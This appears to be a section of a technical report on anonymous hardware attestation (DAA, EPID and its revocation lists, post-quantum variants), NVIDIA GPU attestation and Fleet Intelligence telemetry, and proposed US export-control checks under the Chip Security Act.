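In *A Symbolic Analysis of ECC-based Direct Anonymous Attestation*, Whitefield, Chen and colleagues (2019) found further problems when they tested the standardised elliptic-curve version with another automatic tool. They confirmed that it was secure if every TPM was honest, but without that assumption it lost some of its authentication and secrecy guarantees. A chip maker using DAA today would need to choose a recent version carefully, because a standard and a published proof haven't been enough to rule out mistakes.

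### Signing times on real chips

Much of the research since 2004 has tried to reduce the chip's share of the computation. *A Pairing-Based DAA Scheme Further Reducing TPM Resources* (Brickell and Li, 2010) presents a scheme that requires about a fifth as much computation from the TPM as a then-recent competing scheme. *Direct Anonymous Attestation with Optimal TPM Signing Efficiency* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reduces the chip's part to a single exponentiation to compute ζ^f, which is no more than an ordinary signature requires. The chip can do this computation before the request arrives.

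Signing with this scheme takes about 144 milliseconds using an Infineon TPM 2.0 and a laptop, or 65 if the chip has done the exponentiation in advance. In a prototype for cars, built from an Infineon TPM and a Raspberry Pi, joining took about 820 milliseconds plus the issuer's time, and creating and certifying a new pseudonymous key took another 420. These delays could matter for a car that frequently changes its pseudonym in traffic, but would hardly matter for an accelerator that reports once a minute or less often.

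Speed therefore doesn't explain why so few people have used DAA on TPMs. A 2015 paper by Smyth and colleagues cites an estimate that more than 500 million computers had a TPM version that supports the original scheme, but that owners had switched on only about 5% of those TPMs.

### Post-quantum versions

All deployed DAA schemes depend on the difficulty of factoring large numbers or of finding the exponent used to compute a number like N. A powerful enough quantum computer could do both. An attacker who used one to recover the issuer's secret key could admit fake chips to the group, but the issuer could limit the damage by moving to a new scheme in time.

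Moving later wouldn't protect the anonymity of reports that someone has already saved. An attacker who worked out f from one old report could test it against all the others, just as a verifier does with a leaked secret. An operator that wants its reports to stay anonymous for twenty years has to consider what computers may be able to do by then.

Researchers have designed replacements based on lattice problems, which quantum computers aren't known to solve efficiently. The main obstacle has been signature size. *A Framework for Efficient Lattice based DAA*, by Chen, El Kassem and colleagues, presents a scheme with signatures of around 2 megabytes, at least a hundred times smaller than in earlier designs. *Collaborative, Segregated NIZK (CoSNIZK) and More Efficient Lattice-Based Direct Anonymous Attestation*, by Chen, Hough and El Kassem, reduces this to 38 kilobytes and describes its scheme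 as the first truly practical candidate. The scheme's security depends partly on a recently proposed assumption, which cryptographers have had less time to attack.

Even the older scheme's 2-megabyte signatures might be tolerable for data centres. If 100,000 accelerators each sent one signature a month, the regulator would receive about 200 gigabytes each month, or 3.8 gigabytes with the smaller signatures. Such schemes are much harder to use on a TPM with little memory or in a car that exchanges messages by radio.

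Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) built a scheme from hash functions instead of lattices, using a slightly modified version of the SPHINCS+ signature as the issuer's credential. In March 2024, Lesaignoux and Carmona published an implementation of a post-quantum scheme for vehicles. *A lightweight post quantum anonymous attestation* (2026) combined two established lattice signatures, Dilithium2 and Falcon-512, in another vehicle scheme. The paper describes this scheme as "traceable", whereas the 2004 scheme deliberately gave nobody a way to identify a signer.

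Post-quantum DAA thus still exists only as research designs and test implementations. This is awkward for chip makers because the chip's part of the scheme is in hardware, which is hard to change after sale. The operator can update the host's part, which is ordinary software.

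## Revoking a chip that cannot be identified, and why servers dropped EPID

Under direct anonymous attestation (DAA), verifiers can reject a stolen secret only once someone has published it. Until then, a thief who uses a new random base for each signature can pose as thousands of chips.

*Enhanced Privacy ID* (Brickell and Li, 2009) gives the example of a media server that issues each genuine device a key for decrypting films. Suppose a thief extracts one chip's secret and uses it to collect 500 film keys. When one of those keys turns up in piracy software, the server can cancel it but can't find the other 499.

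Requiring a fixed basename would expose the thief's second request. But the server could then also link every visit by an honest chip, and another server with its own basename still wouldn't recognise the thief.

Brickell and Li, both at Intel, designed Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID) to close this gap. A chip joins a group and signs anonymously, much as in DAA. But an EPID issuer can revoke a stolen secret using a single signature made with it, without knowing the secret or learning which chip it came from.

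### Lists of secrets, signatures and groups

The issuer keeps a list of leaked secrets, which verifiers use as they do in DAA. It also keeps a list of signatures it believes thieves made. Each entry on this second list contains the base and pseudonym from one signature. The verifier sends the second list to a chip before the chip signs, and the chip has to prove that it made none of the signatures on it.

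The issuer needs some evidence of theft before it adds a signature to the revocation list. Slides by Brickell and Li, *Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID)*, use a bank as an example. A customer's chip creates a key pair for logging in, keeps the private key, and sends the bank the public key with an EPID signature. If the private key later turns up in malware, someone must have broken into the chip, because the key should never have left it. The bank doesn't know which chip it was, but it can ask the issuer to add the signature to the list.

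A regulator that receives accelerator reports would have more trouble finding such evidence. A false figure for hours of use looks like a true one, and no secret key turns up in malware to expose it. The regulator might learn of a theft only through an inspection, an informant or a thief's mistake.

Brickell and Li would revoke a chip only if someone had extracted its secret. A stolen or resold device is still genuine, so it stays in the group. They concede that an issuer can probably never revoke an extracted secret that the attacker doesn't use, but such a secret does no harm.

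An issuer can also revoke a whole group, after which verifiers reject every signature under that group's public key. In *Lattice EPID with Efficient Revocation*, Jeudy and Sanders (2026) compare revoking every key to rebooting the system, because all honest members then need new credentials. They think this may be justified after a major breach, such as the theft of the issuer's key, but not in routine cases.

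Other anonymous systems handle revocation differently. *Remote Credential Management with Mutual Attestation for Trusted Execution Environments* (2018) describes one approach in which the issuer regularly changes its public key and lets only unrevoked members update their credentials. Every chip has to contact the issuer after each change. Another approach, designed for smart cards, has an authority recalculate the revocation list for each time period, so an entry from one period doesn't expose the same card in the next. Jeudy and Sanders object that lists of this general kind still let verifiers trace a user within a period, and that the authority can trace everyone.

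A verifier can't use an entry in EPID's signature list to tell which of its old reports came from the same chip, though it could with a leaked secret.

### Proving that a chip did not make a signature

A chip could try to show that it is not the revoked one by raising the listed base to the power of its secret and revealing that the result differs from the listed pseudonym. But the result would be the same each time the chip was checked against that entry, so a reader could use it to link the chip's reports.

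According to Jeudy and Sanders, the original EPID scheme solves this by disguising each entry afresh for every signature. The small numbers from the DAA example, with remainders modulo 23, show how. A thief has stolen the secret f = 7, and the list contains a signature with base 2 and pseudonym 13. An honest chip with the secret f = 4 does the following:

1. It picks a random number r = 3 and raises both parts of the entry to that power, which gives 2^3 = 8 and 13^3 = 12 (mod 23).
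2. It raises the disguised base to the power of its own secret, which gives 8^4 = 2 (mod 23).
3. It sends 8, 12 and 2. The verifier sees that 12 and 2 are different, so the chip's secret can't be the one behind the 13.

The thief would get 8^7 = 12 in the second step. That matches the disguised pseudonym, so the verifier would reject the signature.

If the honest chip responds to the same entry next month and picks r = 5, it sends 9, 4 and 6. In a group of realistic size, a reader can't tell that the same chip sent both sets of numbers.

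The chip must also add a zero-knowledge proof that it used the same r for both parts of the entry, and that the secret in the second step is the one the issuer admitted to the group. Without this proof, the thief could pass by using some other number in the second step.

The chip repeats all of this for every entry, so a list of 1,000 signatures requires 1,000 proofs.

### What a long list costs

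In their slides, Brickell and Li put the extra work for each signature on the revocation list at three exponentiations for the signer and two for the verifier, or less than 10 milliseconds. With 1,000 entries, the extra work could take up to 10 seconds, compared with less than 20 milliseconds for an ordinary signature. The chip can do almost all of it before it receives the message to sign.

The signature also gets longer as the revocation list grows. Faonio, Fiore and colleagues count 8 + 5n group elements in an EPID signature in *Subversion-Resilient Enhanced Privacy ID*, where n is the number of entries on the list and a group element is a number of the same kind as a pseudonym. A signature has 8 elements when the list is empty and 5,008 when it has 1,000 entries.

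Ten seconds would hardly matter for an accelerator that reports once a month, but it could be a nuisance for a cloud customer who waits for an attestation before sending data to each new virtual machine.

Every honest member of the group bears this burden, so issuers have a reason to keep the list short. Checking a signature against a leaked secret takes much less computation, because the chip does no extra work and the verifier does one exponentiation. According to Intel's documentation for its EPID software, the issuer should therefore compare each suspect signature with the secrets it already knows, and add the signature to the list only if none of them matches. If a secret is discovered later, the issuer removes the signatures made with that secret.

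When the lists still get too long, Brickell and Li suggest moving the chips to a new group. Each chip first proves to the issuer that it isn't on either list. They would probably also have the chip use a pseudonym based on the issuer's name, so that a thief whose stolen secret hasn't been detected can't use it to get several new memberships.

### Using the list to identify a chip

Like DAA, EPID has no key for opening signatures, but whoever chooses the revocation list can learn a lot by watching which chips fail.

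Suppose a regulator has an anonymous report from September and wants to know whether a particular accelerator sent it. The regulator puts the September signature on the revocation list and asks the accelerator for its October report. If the accelerator can't produce a valid signature, it probably made the earlier one. With 1,024 old reports, the regulator could list the signatures from half of them, see whether the accelerator fails, and keep halving the candidates. Ten requests would be enough to find the accelerator's earlier report, provided the accelerator kept answering. Faonio and colleagues also note that a maliciously written list may be an attempt to identify the signer.

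An issuer that kept a pseudonym from each chip when the chip joined could also put one particular chip's pseudonym on the revocation list and wait for a chip to fail the check. Brickell and Li openly propose something like this for identity cards in their slides. The government would record a pseudonym when it issued a card, and could later add that pseudonym to a watch list.

The slides also describe a safeguard in which a revocation authority signs each list. The chip carries the authority's public key and doesn't respond to a list without a valid signature. It can also detect whether it is on a list and notify its owner, perhaps after a delay. The signature requirement stops an ordinary website from using its own list, but the revocation authority can still abuse its position. An operator would want to know who the authority was and what evidence it needed before adding an entry.

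The original security model for EPID assumed that a trustworthy party ran the revocation list. As Jeudy and Sanders recount, Sanders and Traoré argued in 2021 that this assumption was too restrictive in practice, and proposed a stronger model in which an attacker can write any list. A list contains only parts of signatures, so a chip can't check that each entry came from a valid one. A hostile verifier could therefore insert malformed entries to make the chip's answers reveal information. Putting complete signatures on the list would let the chip check them, but it would have to verify all of them every time it signed.

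A scheme that is secure in the stronger model protects chips that aren't on the revocation list, but it can't hide the failure of a listed chip, because revoking a chip means making it fail.

A false entry could also shut out an honest chip. Since the list contains only part of a signature, an attacker might need to forge only that part. Jeudy and Sanders credit Chen and colleagues, who published a hash-based EPID scheme in 2024, with identifying the need to rule this out. A wrongful revocation could be as damaging as exposure for an operator whose contracts depend on attestation.

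### Chips that hide an identifier in their signatures

All of this assumes the chip is honest. As with DAA, a malicious chip could hide its serial number in the random parts of its signatures. It could also leak its secret this way, which would let an outsider sign false messages in its name.

Faonio and colleagues deal with this by placing a program or device that they call a sanitizer between the chip and the outside world. It does three jobs:

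- When the chip joins a group, the sanitizer contributes randomness to the chip's secret, so that the manufacturer can't choose the secret in advance.
- When the chip signs, it attaches a proof that it is using the secret from the join. The sanitizer checks this proof and removes it. Otherwise the chip could behave well while joining and then switch to a secret that its maker already knows.
- The sanitizer then replaces the randomness in the signature with its own, which destroys any hidden message. The signature still verifies.

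Earlier designs for TPMs protected the owner by splitting the signing key between the chip and its host computer. Faonio and colleagues argue that this suits Intel's SGX less well. Its protected area and main processor are on the same piece of silicon, so an owner who distrusts one has little reason to trust the other. Their sanitizer holds no secret and doesn't need to exchange messages with the chip during signing, so it could run on a company's network gateway. Several sanitizers from different makers could also process the same signature in turn, and only one would need good randomness.

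Signatures in this scheme have 28 + 2n group elements, where n is the number of entries on the list. They are longer than ordinary EPID signatures if the list has fewer than seven entries, and shorter otherwise. With 1,000 entries, a signature has 2,028 elements, compared with 5,008 in ordinary EPID.

In this scheme, a dishonest sanitizer can reveal the chip's identity, so the party that wants anonymity should run the sanitizer. A chip can also send a signal by deliberately failing to sign. The security argument rules this out by assuming that an unrevoked chip always returns a valid signature, since an operator would notice unexplained errors.

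An operator that doesn't fully trust the manufacturer of its accelerators could run a sanitizer where reports leave the data centre. This might be worthwhile if the manufacturer is in a country whose government also receives the reports.

### Revocation after quantum computers

The revocation proofs also make EPID hard to protect against quantum computers. Jeudy and Sanders compare the available schemes with their own, which uses lattice problems:

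| Scheme | Signature size | Signing time |
|---|---|---|
| Hash functions and block ciphers (2019) | about 200 MB | not given |
| LEPID, based on lattices (2019) | about 850 MB | hundreds of seconds |
| Chen and colleagues, based on hash functions (2024) | about 11.8 MB with 1,000 entries | close to 90 seconds |
| Jeudy and Sanders, based on lattices (2026) | about 170 KB with 10 entries, 5.3 MB with 1,000 | not yet implemented |

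The 2019 lattice scheme disguises every entry much as the original EPID does, and its zero-knowledge proof grows with the list. In Jeudy and Sanders's scheme, the verifier disguises the entries itself, using public numbers. For each signature, the chip creates a temporary key for the Falcon lattice signature and uses it to produce a short value for each entry. The verifier combines these values with one more number from the chip to test whether any entry matches. The chip needs only one zero-knowledge proof, and its size doesn't depend on the list's length.

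The signature still grows by about 5 KB for each entry. If 100,000 accelerators each sent one report a month against a list of 1,000 entries, the regulator would receive about 530 GB a month, which a data centre could handle. It is unknown whether an accelerator's security processor could produce 1,000 Falcon values in a reasonable time. Jeudy and Sanders expect their scheme to be faster than the hash-based one, judging by its components rather than by measurement.

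They also claim that theirs is the only post-quantum EPID scheme proven secure against malicious lists. In their scheme, a chip refuses to sign if it finds that a list reuses certain values from the chip's earlier signatures.

### EPID in Intel's processors

Billions of chips contain EPID, according to Jeudy and Sanders, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has standardised it. One prominent use was in Intel's SGX.

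Early versions of SGX were mainly for personal computers, whose owners might not want websites to recognise their machines. In *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* (2018), Intel explained that it had also noticed a lack of services for checking TPM attestations. It therefore ran its own free service for SGX, based on EPID to protect users' privacy.

EPID lets anyone with a group's public key check a signature, but *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) points out that Intel didn't publish the group keys. A company that wanted to check a report therefore had to send it to Intel, which replied with a verdict. The chip was anonymous, but Intel saw every report a company asked it to check, and no company could check one while Intel's service was down.

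The service also controlled revocation. A company fetched the current signature revocation list from Intel and passed it to the machine under test, which signed against it. Even a valid machine failed if it used the wrong list. Intel warned that this would happen if the machine signed against an empty list when its group contained revoked members.

By December 2018, large enterprises and service providers had told Intel that they wanted to build their own attestation services. Intel offered them DCAP, which uses a certificate for each machine. On servers with a new feature, owners could also decide which programs may read the permanent identifier that a machine uses to fetch its certificate. Intel had previously made that decision, partly to prevent misuse where privacy mattered.

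Intel dropped EPID from its server line for large data centres with the third generation of Xeon Scalable processors, but kept it in consumer chips with SGX and the smaller Xeon E servers. In a support article last reviewed in October 2022, Intel wrote that customers had moved to the certificates mainly because they offered "more control, relying less on Intel infrastructure".

Intel ended the EPID service on 2 April 2025. By then, many of the products that used it were no longer supported, and newer ones worked only with DCAP. Intel recommended that the remaining users build on DCAP or switch to its Trust Authority service. On 5 March 2026, Intel removed the EPID attestation code from its SGX software for Linux and stopped distributing the enclaves that had supported it (Intel, 2026).

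### Whether anonymity was the problem

Intel's explanation concerns who ran the service, not the anonymous signatures. Customers using EPID couldn't check the reports themselves because Intel hadn't published the group keys. If Intel had published them along with the revocation lists, a data centre could have run its own EPID verifier. The customers' choice therefore doesn't show whether they would have rejected anonymous signatures that they could check themselves.

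Some of them probably would have, since one of Intel's reasons for offering DCAP was that some environments have requirements that conflict with EPID's privacy. A company that checks its own servers usually wants to know which one has failed so that it can repair it. Anonymity is of little use to that company, since it already owns the machines.

Certificates also make revocation simpler. The verifier looks up a certificate on a list, and the chip doesn't have to do anything. With EPID, the current signature revocation list has to reach each chip before it signs, and an old list can make an uncompromised machine fail attestation. A data centre with no internet connection could store copies of the lists, but that would be more work.

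Server operators gave up built-in unlinkability and got more control over their own attestation. The switch is weak evidence that anonymous attestation is unworkable. EPID ran for years on ordinary computers, and Intel's stated reasons for retiring it don't include slow signatures, long revocation lists or a failure of the cryptography. But those reasons are Intel's own account of a commercial decision, and we can infer little from them about what would happen if operators had to report to someone they wanted to hide their machines from.

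### What a leaked server key would do

In 2025, researchers reported that they had obtained attestation keys from server processors. An anonymous scheme therefore has to allow for stolen keys, and the damage depends on what verifiers know about the theft:

| What verifiers have | Certificate for each chip | EPID with random bases | EPID with a monthly basename |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stolen secret | They reject that chip's certificate | They reject every signature made with the secret | They reject every signature made with the secret |
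| Only a signature made with it | They reject that chip's certificate | The issuer lists the signature, and every chip has to prove it didn't make it | They can reject the pseudonym for that month, and the issuer can list the signature |
| No sign of the theft | The thief can pose as that chip | The thief can pose as any number of chips | The thief can pose as one chip a month to each verifier |

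The last row matters most to a regulator that distrusts the operator. An operator with physical access to 10,000 accelerators can choose which one to attack and work on it for months. If the reports use random bases, one stolen secret would let the operator sign for any number of nonexistent accelerators. It could also let some real accelerators run without reporting and send false reports in their place. A monthly basename limits each stolen secret to one pseudonym a month. If the real chip also reports, the regulator sees the same pseudonym twice.

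Revoking individual secrets works only if thefts are rare, as Brickell and Li assumed. If the same attack works on every chip of a model, the issuer can't know which secrets are still safe and may have to revoke the whole group. The uncompromised chips would then need to join a new group, normally by using their factory endorsement keys to prove they are genuine. If the attack also exposes those keys, the thief can join the new group. To prevent this, before creating the new group, the manufacturer would have to either replace the hardware or fix the weakness with a firmware update and give the chips new keys that the attacker couldn't calculate from the old ones.

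## What accelerators sign today and what vendors and operators receive

Each NVIDIA data-centre GPU has its own certificate, and a report shows which GPU signed it. Intel's server customers moved to the same model after EPID. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its verification service states in a privacy notice that the company collects each GPU's identity and certificates that "uniquely identify your GPU". The GPU therefore has an anonymity set of one for anyone who receives these certificates with a report. AMD's server processors, however, can sign with a key that identifies only the cloud provider.

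### Where a GPU's key comes from

NVIDIA runs the certificate system, Device Identity Services, for its own devices. Each data-centre GPU gets its certificate during manufacture, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*, a Vietnamese news report that cites The Register. CafeF doesn't explain whether the factory or the GPU generates the private key. Either way, NVIDIA could forge reports, as any certifier can.

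The certificates also depend on the GPU's firmware. NVIDIA's verification software checks that a firmware identifier in the certificate matches the one in the signed report, which suggests a layered certificate chain like DICE's. NVIDIA documents DICE certificates for a separate product, the external root-of-trust chips in some of its hardware. It doesn't support other companies' attestation certificates on those chips. If the same rule applies to its GPUs, a cloud provider can keep a list of the GPUs it owns but can't replace NVIDIA's certificates with its own.

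The report contains measurements of the driver and the vBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU. The verified result also shows whether secure boot is on, whether debugging is enabled on the GPU and, optionally, which ports connect it to NVSwitches, the chips that join several GPUs (NVIDIA lists all of these as claims). Debugging matters to a customer because it might let the operator look inside a running workload.

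### Checking a report locally or through NVIDIA

NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) does the whole check online. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues at Intel and NVIDIA explain that it gets the reference values and revocation status from NVIDIA's servers and returns the result in an NVIDIA-signed token. A relying party then needs to check only the token's signature. Intel's verification service forwards GPU evidence to NVIDIA and puts the returned token inside its own, so a customer gets one result for the processor and the GPU together.

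A customer can also run the checks itself. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its attestation software, the command-line tool uses a local verifier unless the user chooses the remote one. But NVIDIA labels its online service the most secure option, in a page titled *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*.

That ranking makes sense for a developer who runs the verifier on a rented server, where the operator could tamper with the verifier to report a pass but couldn't forge NVIDIA's signature on a token. The token's advantage largely disappears if the developer runs the verifier on their own computer, which is possible because the tool accepts evidence from a file. The developer then has to trust NVIDIA's certificates and reference values, but not NVIDIA's servers to apply the rules correctly.

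Even when the check runs locally, NVIDIA can probably tell which GPU someone is checking, and when. The tool has settings for the addresses of the reference-value and revocation servers, and the example addresses are NVIDIA's. A revocation query normally contains the serial number of the certificate being checked. Reusing stored answers would avoid the query, but the verifier checks each answer for a fresh nonce. With Intel's DCAP, by contrast, a data centre can cache everything the verifier needs.

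### The Fleet Intelligence agent

Attestation checks a GPU's identity and software. NVIDIA has a separate opt-in service, Fleet Intelligence, for monitoring what fleets of GPUs are doing. NVIDIA announced it in December 2025 and made it generally available on 11 May 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026). It is free for companies that own or operate data-centre GPUs and for cloud tenants.

The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each host and enrols it with a token from the customer's NVIDIA account. The agent reads the GPU's state but can't change its settings. NVIDIA (2026) publishes the source code under the Apache licence, so customers can check what the agent sends.

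NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the data the agent collects and gives a reason for each item. The agent identifies the machine by its hostname, private and public IP addresses and several permanent identifiers. It reports the serial number of each GPU, mainly so the owner can track repairs and warranties. The regular readings include power, temperature, memory use and errors. They also include the activity of the tensor cores, which do most of the arithmetic in neural networks, and the traffic on NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs.

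By default, the agent sends these readings every minute, updates the inventory every hour and attests every 24 hours (NVIDIA's *Configuration*). It therefore sends 1,440 sets of unsigned readings for each signed report. The operator can change the intervals or switch off any of these functions.

For the daily check, the agent collects signed measurements from the GPU and sends them to NRAS, which returns a pass or fail result to Fleet Intelligence. The agent stores the address of a nonce server when it enrols, so NVIDIA presumably supplies the nonce.

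A dashboard hosted by NVIDIA shows the customer the inventory, the outcome of the integrity checks, and graphs of utilisation, temperature and power. Customers can sort machines into "compute zones", such as data centres, states or countries. According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, the service keeps data for 365 days unless the customer chooses another period.

### Which readings the GPU signs

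NVIDIA describes signing only for the measurements that the agent collects for attestation. In NVIDIA's *Architecture*, ordinary readings pass from the GPU through the driver and two layers of monitoring software to the agent, all of which run on the host. None of these steps adds a hardware signature. CafeF reports that the GPU's certificate signs the whole package of readings, including power and temperature, but NVIDIA's documents don't support this.

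| Information | Where it comes from | How an operator could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Driver and firmware measurements | Signed by the GPU | Attack the GPU or steal its key |
| GPU identity during attestation | The GPU's certificate | Attack the GPU or steal its key |
| GPU serial number in the inventory | Host software | Alter the agent or the software beneath it |
| Utilisation, memory use and tensor-core activity | Host software | The same |
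| Power, energy and temperature | Host software | The same |
| NVLink traffic | Host software | The same |
| Hostname and IP addresses | Host software | Change the host's settings or alter the agent |
| Compute zone | The operator's own label | Enter a different label |

The agent's open licence makes it easier for operators to inspect the software, but also to modify it dishonestly. If a GPU were busy 90% of the time and the operator changed the agent to report 5%, the GPU would still pass its daily check because its firmware and driver would be unaltered. The agent's login credentials would also be valid, but they show only that the data came from an enrolled machine.

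Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, so the older Hopper generation doesn't get even the firmware check. Hopper GPUs can attest by other means, but all the data the dashboard shows for them is reported by the host.

### What each recipient learns

| Recipient | From attestation | From telemetry | What it needs other records for |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Which GPU its service checked, the IP address behind the request, and when | Every field an enrolled machine sends | Which developer is using the machine |
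| Cloud operator | Whether its GPUs are genuine and run approved software | The same readings, on the dashboard or directly from its hosts | What a customer is computing, beyond the broad type of work |
| AI developer renting GPUs | Whether the GPUs are genuine, and whether it has rented the same ones before | Readings from its own machines, if it can run the agent there | How the operator's other customers use theirs |

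A developer mainly wants attestation to protect its data. For example, it can keep a model encrypted and release the key only after a verifier has approved the GPU. NVIDIA describes this arrangement for encrypted software images and other secrets, with the customer running the verifier in a trusted environment. That verifier can still pass the GPU evidence to NRAS, and NVIDIA then learns that someone at a certain address has just checked a certain GPU.

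The operator knows more than the other two because it has the contracts and usually assigns the machines, so it can match each set of readings to a named customer. It could read most of the same figures without Fleet Intelligence, because NVIDIA's monitoring software also works locally, but with the service NVIDIA receives them too.

NVIDIA calls the telemetry "customer managed", but it also plans to collect what it calls anonymous signals about faults across all its customers and use them to predict failures. The machines send serial numbers and IP addresses along with their readings, so any anonymity depends on NVIDIA removing these after the data arrives. Users of a Privacy CA similarly rely on its promise to keep no logs. For NRAS, NVIDIA says it will delete identifying data when it no longer needs it for the service, security or troubleshooting, but gives no fixed period.

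An operator can avoid sending any readings to NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Usage* describes an offline mode that writes them to local files and a command that removes a machine from the service. A developer that only rents the machines may not have that choice and would have to ask the operator what it sends to NVIDIA.

### What telemetry could reveal about training plans

Fleet Intelligence readings could reveal something about a developer's plans. This is an inference from the fields themselves, since NVIDIA's documents don't describe anyone using the readings this way, but some of NVIDIA's stated reasons for collecting them support it. NVIDIA says energy totals help show "which workloads or tenants consume the most power over time". It also associates one tensor-core reading with training and inference in 16-bit precision, and another with quantised inference, which runs a finished model using numbers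 stored in fewer bits to save memory and time.

Suppose 20,000 GPUs in one data centre all become busy within a few minutes of each other. They exchange heavy NVLink traffic for 60 days, apart from a few pauses when they all stop and restart together. This is what one large training run would look like. The serial numbers give the number of GPUs and the model name gives their peak speed. If the peak is 10^15 operations per second and the tensor cores are active for 40% of the time, the total is about

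20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 5,184,000 seconds ≈ 4 × 10^25 operations

The real total could be lower, since a tensor core can count as active without working at full speed. A rival could still use this figure to judge roughly how large a model the developer can train, and use the end of the run to estimate when to expect it.

Other changes could help predict what the developer will do next. A shift from 16-bit work to quantised inference might mean the developer is preparing to release the model. A few thousand new serial numbers at an unfamiliar IP address might mean it has a new data centre. The agent also reports each machine's private address, which NVIDIA says helps group hosts on the same network, and each GPU's position inside its server. Combined with the traffic figures, these give a rough idea of which machines are working together.

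These inferences could easily be wrong. The 16-bit reading covers both training and inference, so a large public chatbot could produce some of the same patterns. A company running hundreds of small experiments could use as many operations as one running a single big job. The fields NVIDIA lists contain no model weights, training data or prompts. They have no entry for a customer's name, but a hostname could contain one, and it may be publicly known that a particular developer has rented the whole site.

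The operator can hide some of this. One of NVIDIA's sample configurations switches off the profiling component, which appears to supply the tensor-core readings, but power and utilisation readings would still show when a run starts and stops. The operator could also have the agent export once a day and leave the "lookback" at its default of one minute. If the settings work as NVIDIA describes, the service would then receive about one minute of readings a day, which would be of little use for finding faults. Reporting only daily totals would be a better compromise, but a daily total of 20,000 GPU-days of heavy use would still reveal a large run.

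Attestation alone reveals much less. Daily checks of 20,000 GPUs would show that the operator has them and which software versions they run, but not how heavily they are used. An operator could attest through NRAS without sharing the telemetry.

### The location feature and the dispute over backdoors

Shortly before the announcement in December 2025, Reuters reported that NVIDIA had privately demonstrated a way to indicate which country a chip is in. According to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, which relays the report, customers could install the feature as an optional software update. It would use the GPU's confidential-computing functions and estimate location from how long messages take to reach NVIDIA's servers. An NVIDIA official compared its accuracy to that of other internet services. NVIDIA planned to offer it first on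 Blackwell chips, which have better attestation features, and was looking at options for older ones.

NVIDIA's general-availability announcement doesn't mention measuring delays, and its documentation lists only the machine's IP address and compute zone as location information. Since version 1.4.2 of the service, the operator's agent has supplied the zone (NVIDIA's *Inventory*), so the zone is the operator's own claim. An uncooperative operator could enter a false zone and change the address the agent reports. These two fields therefore can't pinpoint that operator's GPUs, although Jacobs wrote in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the service can "pinpoint" each GPU. Jacobs also thought the service would do little to stop smuggling as long as operators could decline to use it.

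American calls for location checks had by then caused trouble for NVIDIA in China. The country's top cybersecurity regulator summoned the company and asked whether its chips contain backdoors that would let the United States bypass their security. NVIDIA strongly denied that they do. When it announced the monitoring service, it said its GPUs have no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling* quotes a further statement that neither NVIDIA nor a remote actor can disable a GPU: "There is no kill switch".

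Fleet Intelligence is consistent with that statement, because its agent only reads data and the operator can remove it without stopping the GPU. But NVIDIA can revoke a GPU's certificate. For a cloud provider that sells confidential computing, revocation could be nearly as costly as losing the GPU, because customers who require attestation would stop using it. Revocation would not affect a laboratory that uses its own GPUs and never attests.

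The question about backdoors is harder to settle. Customers can read the agent's source code, but the regulator asked about the chips, and that code doesn't show what a GPU's firmware or circuits do. Someone would have to examine those directly, and even a thorough examination might miss a well-hidden flaw. Reuters noted that software experts think NVIDIA could build location checks without weakening its chips' security, which supports the feature but isn't evidence about what the existing chips contain.

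The service has also become less optional since its launch. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reported that cloud providers in the region had to enrol to become official NVIDIA partners, which get preferred access to chips. According to the same report, NVIDIA did not automatically receive location data from every user. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require the tool at all neoclouds (specialist companies that rent out GPUs for AI) outside the United States (Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). By then the tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Operators can still switch off the agent, but according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, NVIDIA hasn't disclosed what would happen to a company that did.

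## Reports to states: location, use and control of the keys

NVIDIA could reverse its decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad, but the Chip Security Act would give the US Commerce Department legal power to demand checks on exported AI chips. Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster introduced the act in the House of Representatives in May 2025 as H.R. 3447, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. Republican Tom Cotton leads the Senate version, S. 1705.

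By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March (ZDNet Korea, *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, 2026). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to let negotiators attach it to the annual defence bill, the last lawmaker whose agreement they needed. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* attributes this to unnamed sources, who said the bill had changed very little. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet passed that year's.

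*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers circulated several revised texts in November. Huizenga (2026) offered a full version for the defence bill in June, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. The final wording may differ from the June version.

### What exporters would have to show

The bill has become less strict since 2025. AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), a copy of the original House text, gives Commerce 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. The Senate text published by the U.S. Congress has the same deadline. The June 2026 version allows a year and no longer makes location verification compulsory. Exporters would instead need a reliable way to tell whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern". These destinations are countries under a US arms embargo,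 such as China, and any others that Commerce names.

Commerce could accept four kinds of check and could vary them by region and company:

| Check | Who provides the evidence | Does the chip need a signing key? |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic audit or inventory on site | An inspector | No |
| Periodic statement that all chips are accounted for | A US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another company that Commerce considers reliable | No |
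| Timed message to a trusted server | The chip's software or firmware, and the server | Yes, if the reply has to identify the chip |
| Another method that Commerce finds convincing | Depends on the method | Depends on the method |

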